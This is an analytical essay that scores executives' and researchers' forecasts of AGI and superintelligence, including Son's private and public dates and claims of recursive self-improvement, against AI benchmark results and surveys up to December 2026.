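There is no agreed way to tell whether one mind is 10,000 times as smart as another. Son's 2017 forecast shows the problem best because it used IQ. Test designers set the average IQ at 100, so 1,000 times the average would be 100,000. But an IQ score only shows where someone ranks among other people. Designers scale the scores so that about two thirds of people fall within 15 points of the average. Only about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more, and roughly 8 billion people are alive, so a score of 100,000 has no meaning.

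Speed is easier to measure, but it is a poor test of superintelligence. An AI that worked 10,000 times as fast as a person would finish a 2,000-hour working year in 12 minutes. Computers passed that mark in arithmetic long ago, and a bad chess player with 10,000 times as long to think may still lose to a good one. The number of copies is a poor test too. Ten thousand AI systems, each as able as one person, would be a large workforce, but many companies have more than 10,000 employees, and few people would call those companies superintelligent.

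Son's multiples are also inconsistent. If intelligence could be added up across people, ten times the intelligence of all humanity would be about 80 billion times that of one person. The AI he expected by 2030 would then be eight million times as smart as the superintelligence he later predicted for 2034. He probably meant something less literal in 2023, perhaps ten times as smart as any one person, which would match the top of his 2024 range for AGI. In June 2026 he described superintelligence only as "exponentially smarter than all of us", which is even harder to check.

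### The date Son kept to himself

In that June 2026 interview with CNBC, Son said superintelligence was coming "in the next two years". He also said his ten-year forecast from 2024 had been deliberately cautious. Quartz quotes him as saying, "I thought it was coming in four years instead of 10 years."

By Son's account, his private forecast has stayed at June 2028, which was four years away in June 2024 and two years away in June 2026. That is a slippage of 0. His public date moved six years earlier over the same two years, a slippage of minus 3. Musk's date for AI smarter than all people combined has a slippage of 1, so if Son is telling the truth, his private forecast has been much steadier than Musk's.

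There is some support for his account. In 2023 he said AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, so he may well have thought ten years too long in 2024. But that forecast also shows that he was sometimes willing to give early dates in public. His private date of June 2028 fits awkwardly with what he told shareholders about AGI, because it falls exactly in the middle of the period when he expected AGI, June 2027 to June 2029. Either his AGI date was cautious too, or he thought AI might go from human level to 10,000 times human level in a year or less.

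A private forecast can't be scored, because nobody recorded it before the outcome was known. People also tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so Son could sincerely misremember what he expected. With two dates for the same event, he can also claim success more easily, citing his private forecast if superintelligence arrives in 2028 and what he told shareholders if it arrives in 2032. The fair approach is to score only his public forecasts, which are "within ten years", open until June 2034, and "the next two years", open until June 2028.

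Son's admission also makes his other forecasts less useful. If he gave shareholders a timeline two and a half times as long as the one he believed, a reader can't tell whether he has adjusted the latest one as well, or in which direction.

### Models that design models

Son forecasts two years because he believes AI has started to design its own successors. He said he had learned from Altman and OpenAI's engineers that "a model is designing" a future OpenAI model. Each new model would then produce a smarter one, human engineers couldn't keep up, and the result would be superintelligence. AI researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

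Oddly, this news did not change his private estimate of the date. He presented it as a sign that superintelligence was close, but by his own account his estimate two years earlier was already 2028. The news may have made him more confident, though he gave no probability on either occasion.

The argument depends on how much each model improves on the last. Setting aside the problem of measurement, if AI starts at human level and each generation is twice as smart as the one before, it takes 14 generations to reach 10,000 times human level. To fit into two years, each generation would have to take less than two months. If the gains shrink instead, say 100% in the first generation, 50% in the second, 25% in the third and so on, AI never gets past about 4.8 times human level. Son assumes that the gains will not shrink like this, but gives no evidence.

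After a model is designed, a developer also has to train it on a great many chips, which are scarce. NVIDIA expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until its 2028 financial year ends in January 2028, five months before Son's date. AI-designed models might need fewer chips, but supplying enough for a new generation every two months looks very hard.

OpenAI did not confirm what Son said. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company would not discuss unreleased models. The spokesperson pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model announced in February 2026, which OpenAI calls its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Its developers used early versions to diagnose problems in the model's own training, oversee its deployment and evaluate test results, which is useful engineering work but well short of designing the next model.

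An OpenAI research paper in June found "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, according to Quartz. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as AI designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. It said this had not happened yet, though it might happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Huang used a looser definition in August, when he told analysts that AI was already "kind of recursive". He meant that an agent can finish a job, note how to do it better and save the note in a file for next time. This improves the agent's instructions but doesn't change the underlying model, so it gives little support to Son's forecast.

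Son has sounded more worried since the summer. In Kyoto on October 4, he said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries would have to build trust to control it (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*). At the shareholders' meeting in June, The Next Web reported, he asked for another 10 or 15 years to pursue superintelligence. That would keep him at SoftBank until at least 2036, eight years after he expects superintelligence to arrive.

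## How the forecasts have turned out

Most of the executives' forecasts are not due yet. Those that have come due mostly predicted dates that were too early, though one OpenAI forecast from late 2025 was much too cautious.

### Forecasts already due

Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and it wasn't. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed, and Marcus agrees. Musk didn't say how to test his prediction, but the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives an idea of the gap. They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and the best agent matched or beat a paid professional's work on 2.5% of them. This is a harsh test of being smarter than one person, because hardly anyone could do all those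 jobs well, but a good animator or architect would probably have scored higher than 2.5%.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, correctly predicted that AI would write a growing share of code, but he was also too early, by at least several months. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Eight months after that deadline, Anthropic put the share for its own code at "more than 80%", and few companies use AI as heavily.

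Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, which is a little harsh because Altman said only that it might happen. Programmers did start handing work to agents in 2025, but it is hard to find many companies whose output materially changed.

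One forecast, in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), was too cautious. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but ten months after publication its agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

| Forecast | Due date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020: AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | None given | Missed |
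| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Share of new code | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024: AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | None given | Missed; best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Material change in companies' output | Probably missed |
| Altman, October 2025: an AI "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI's own judgment | Met, according to OpenAI |
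| Musk, October 2024: AI does anything one person can | October 2026 at the latest | Any task a person can do | Missed; best model completed 41.3% of freelance projects |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | New scientific results | Met and far exceeded |

### What AI can do in December 2026

The best evidence for the optimists comes from mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then the best-known open question about prime numbers.

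These proofs are mainly relevant to Musk's nearer threshold, AI that is "smarter than any one human". AI has arguably met it in mathematics if the phrase means beating the best people at the hardest intellectual problems. A few spectacular proofs are not enough to show that it has met the stricter reading, that no person does anything better. AI still makes mistakes in mathematics. OpenAI released a large batch of results on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

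Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models get 96% to 98% right on a single try. Those scores would meet Huang's 2023 definition of AGI, which was results "fairly competitive to a normal human" on tests of basic intelligence.

The same five models average only 86% when they have to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. This matters most for DeepMind's definition, which includes perception as one of its ten faculties.

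The exam probably overstates how often AI fails at easy things, because each question was based on one that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. People also make careless mistakes.

Hard exams are a better test of Huang's 2024 forecast that AI would do well on every test people can imagine. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Huang to write that AGI had arrived, scores 57.2%. Huang suggested a pass mark of eight percent better than most people, and both models easily clear it because most people would get almost none of these questions right. People could still disagree about whether 57% or 74% counts as doing well.

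Paid work is harder for AI than exams. Fable 5.2 completes 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, compared with 2.5% thirteen months earlier and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Musk's August 2026 forecast was that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, but the best model still falls short on most of these digital projects.

The index is also relevant to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, though Altman has called AGI "a very sloppy term". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared the start of the "AGI era" when the company launched Astra in September, TechSpot reported. Astra completes 20.8% of the freelance projects in the index. These are only a small part of the economy, but AI is unlikely to do better at nursing or building, so Brockman's declaration is hard to reconcile with the charter's definition.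 OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defines AGI as at least $100 billion in profit, which is even further off. Kahn reported in March that OpenAI didn't expect to break even until 2030.

Son's forecast depends on AI improving itself, so OpenAI's measurements of its own research are the most relevant to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

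Son's claim that a model is designing its successor is getting closer to the truth. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. At that rate, progress that once took six months would take a little over three. Son's two-year forecast requires much faster progress.

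### Forecasts still open

In January 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of the year, which is now weeks away. On a strict reading, this will almost certainly prove wrong, since the best models still fail some easy questions about pictures. But Musk gave 2027 as the latest date, so the forecast can't be finally judged wrong for another year.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In an October 2024 essay he defined it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. He said it should also be able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. AI can now prove such theorems, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to run ambiguous engineering work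 for days. It is less clear that AI can write such novels, and Marcus lists prize-winning fiction among the things machines still can't do. Of the executives' forecasts for general AI, Anthropic's looks the closest to coming true on time.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. His co-founder Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

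Shane Legg's forecast is the oldest. In a December 2009 blog post, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. He repeated both in 2011, and in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50% chance by 2028, so his forecast had barely changed in 14 years. The outcome won't show that forecast to be simply right or wrong, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way.

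| Forecast | Due date | Measure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | None given | Arguably met in mathematics only |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Amodei's definition | Partly met |
| Suleyman, February 2026: most white-collar tasks automated | February to August 2027 | Share of tasks AI can do alone | 41.3% of freelance projects |
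| Musk, August 2026: "anything digital" | End of 2027 | Skilled people no longer better at any screen-based task | Not met |
| Son, June 2026: superintelligence | June 2028 | None agreed | Not met |
| Legg, 2009 to 2023: human-level AI, 50% chance | 2028 | What people can typically do | Close, with gaps such as perception |
| Huang, March 2024: AI does well on every human test | March 2029 | No fixed list of tests | Close on written exams |
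| Hassabis, January 2026: AGI, 50% chance | End of 2030 | All human cognitive abilities | Not met |

Nobody will ever be able to score Huang's undefined "AGI has arrived", Son's unrecorded private date of 2028 or Musk's forecast about "sentient compute".

### Financial interest

If money explained the early dates, executives with AI to sell would forecast AGI sooner than equally knowledgeable people with a smaller financial stake, and nearly all their wrong forecasts would be too early. Some evidence supports this. Musk and Amodei were both too early, and Son gave his shortest AGI forecast at a sales event. Fortune (2024) noted that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell.

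That pattern fits Musk's forecasts about his cars better than his forecasts about AI. He gave his own product, Grok 5, a 10% chance of reaching AGI, one of his most cautious forecasts. OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to promise significant discoveries soon, but it forecast them for 2028.

Several people predicted early dates for AGI before they had much to gain from doing so. Legg published his prediction in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records the failure of that forecast. Simon was a professor and may have wanted research grants, but there was no AI industry at the time, so he had no AI shares to promote.

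Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies or invest in them. Early dates and large stakes would then go together even if nobody exaggerated. One test is whether a person's forecast changes when their stake does. In 2020, when he had no AI company of his own, Musk expected AI to overtake people within five years; in 2024, when he had xAI, he expected it within two. That fits the financial explanation, but AI had also improved greatly in between.

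Some insiders have spoken against their companies' commercial interests. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Binding rules would cost OpenAI money, so the cynical explanation that warnings about a product's power are good advertising seems incomplete.

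### Inside knowledge

The heads of AI laboratories see new models before the public does. If this helps them forecast, their predictions should be more accurate than outsiders' predictions, mostly over months rather than years, and outsiders should later move toward their view.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd found that he had also underestimated progress, even though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

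AI Forecast Ledger gives a much worse impression, as only one of its five settled forecasts came true. This is compatible with Todd's assessment, because the website counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd looks at how late it was. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. If other forecasts also took one to three times as long as predicted, Son's superintelligence would arrive between June 2028 and June 2032, and Musk's April 2024 forecast for the nearer threshold would come true between the end of 2025 and mid-2029. This is a rough guide at best, since Todd's evidence covers only 18 months, and Simon's 20-year forecast has still not come true after 61 years.

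Insiders do have information that others lack. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in the first half of 2026, Brockman called it "a beginning point" and the company's chief scientist promised big leaps ahead, The Decoder reported. GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof followed within months. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Public tests are becoming less useful too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

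The advantage of inside knowledge doesn't last long. OpenAI knew its own unreleased models better than anyone in November 2025, but did not foresee what those models would do ten months later. Amodei misjudged how fast programmers would adopt AI over just six months, perhaps because adoption depended on thousands of other companies. The advantage also barely applies to the three best-known forecasters. Huang sells chips to the laboratories, and Son got his news from Altman. Musk owns a laboratory, but by his own account its models trail the best.

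### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Musk's predicted dates for AGI have moved later since 2024, while those of researchers and public forecasters moved sharply earlier. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast for machines outperforming people at every task stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022, then fell to 2047 in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020. By early 2025 it was 2031, according to Todd's review for the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

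| Forecaster | Earlier date | Later date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (2023) | 13 years earlier |
| Metaculus, AGI | About 2070 (2020) | 2031 (2025) | About 39 years earlier |
| Legg, human-level AI | 2028 (2009) | 2028 (2023) | None |
| Musk, nearer threshold | End of 2025 (April 2024) | End of 2027 (August 2026) | Two years later |

The surveys' answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 the same researchers gave 2047 when asked about automating every task and 2116 when asked about automating every occupation. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of them had no settled view.

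Researchers and forecasters have also predicted some easily checked AI milestones too late. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in 2022. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. The superforecasters' estimate has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

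Outside researchers and forecasters have moved toward the executives' dates, as they would if the executives had inside knowledge. But this doesn't prove that the executives had it, because some outsiders may have copied their predictions from the news. The outsiders had also seen ChatGPT for themselves, which may have changed their forecasts.

### Whose forecasts people remember

Older predictions give another reason for caution. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. Musk's date for his nearer threshold has similarly stayed a year or two away. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to say so publicly, and the research group AI Impacts later found that public predictions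 tend to be earlier than those in surveys, though by less than a decade at the median.

Lists of failures are even less representative. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions collects only forecasts that were too early, such as Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (it took 39). It would leave out anyone who thought in 2022 that AI would need decades to solve a famous mathematical problem.

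Musk, Huang and Son are among the most quoted people in technology, but three people are far too few to represent its executives. Arvind Krishna, IBM's CEO, said in late 2025 that today's technology had a zero to 1% chance of leading to AGI. His forecast also suits his company, since IBM does not compete to build the largest models, but it received much less attention than the claim that "AGI has arrived".
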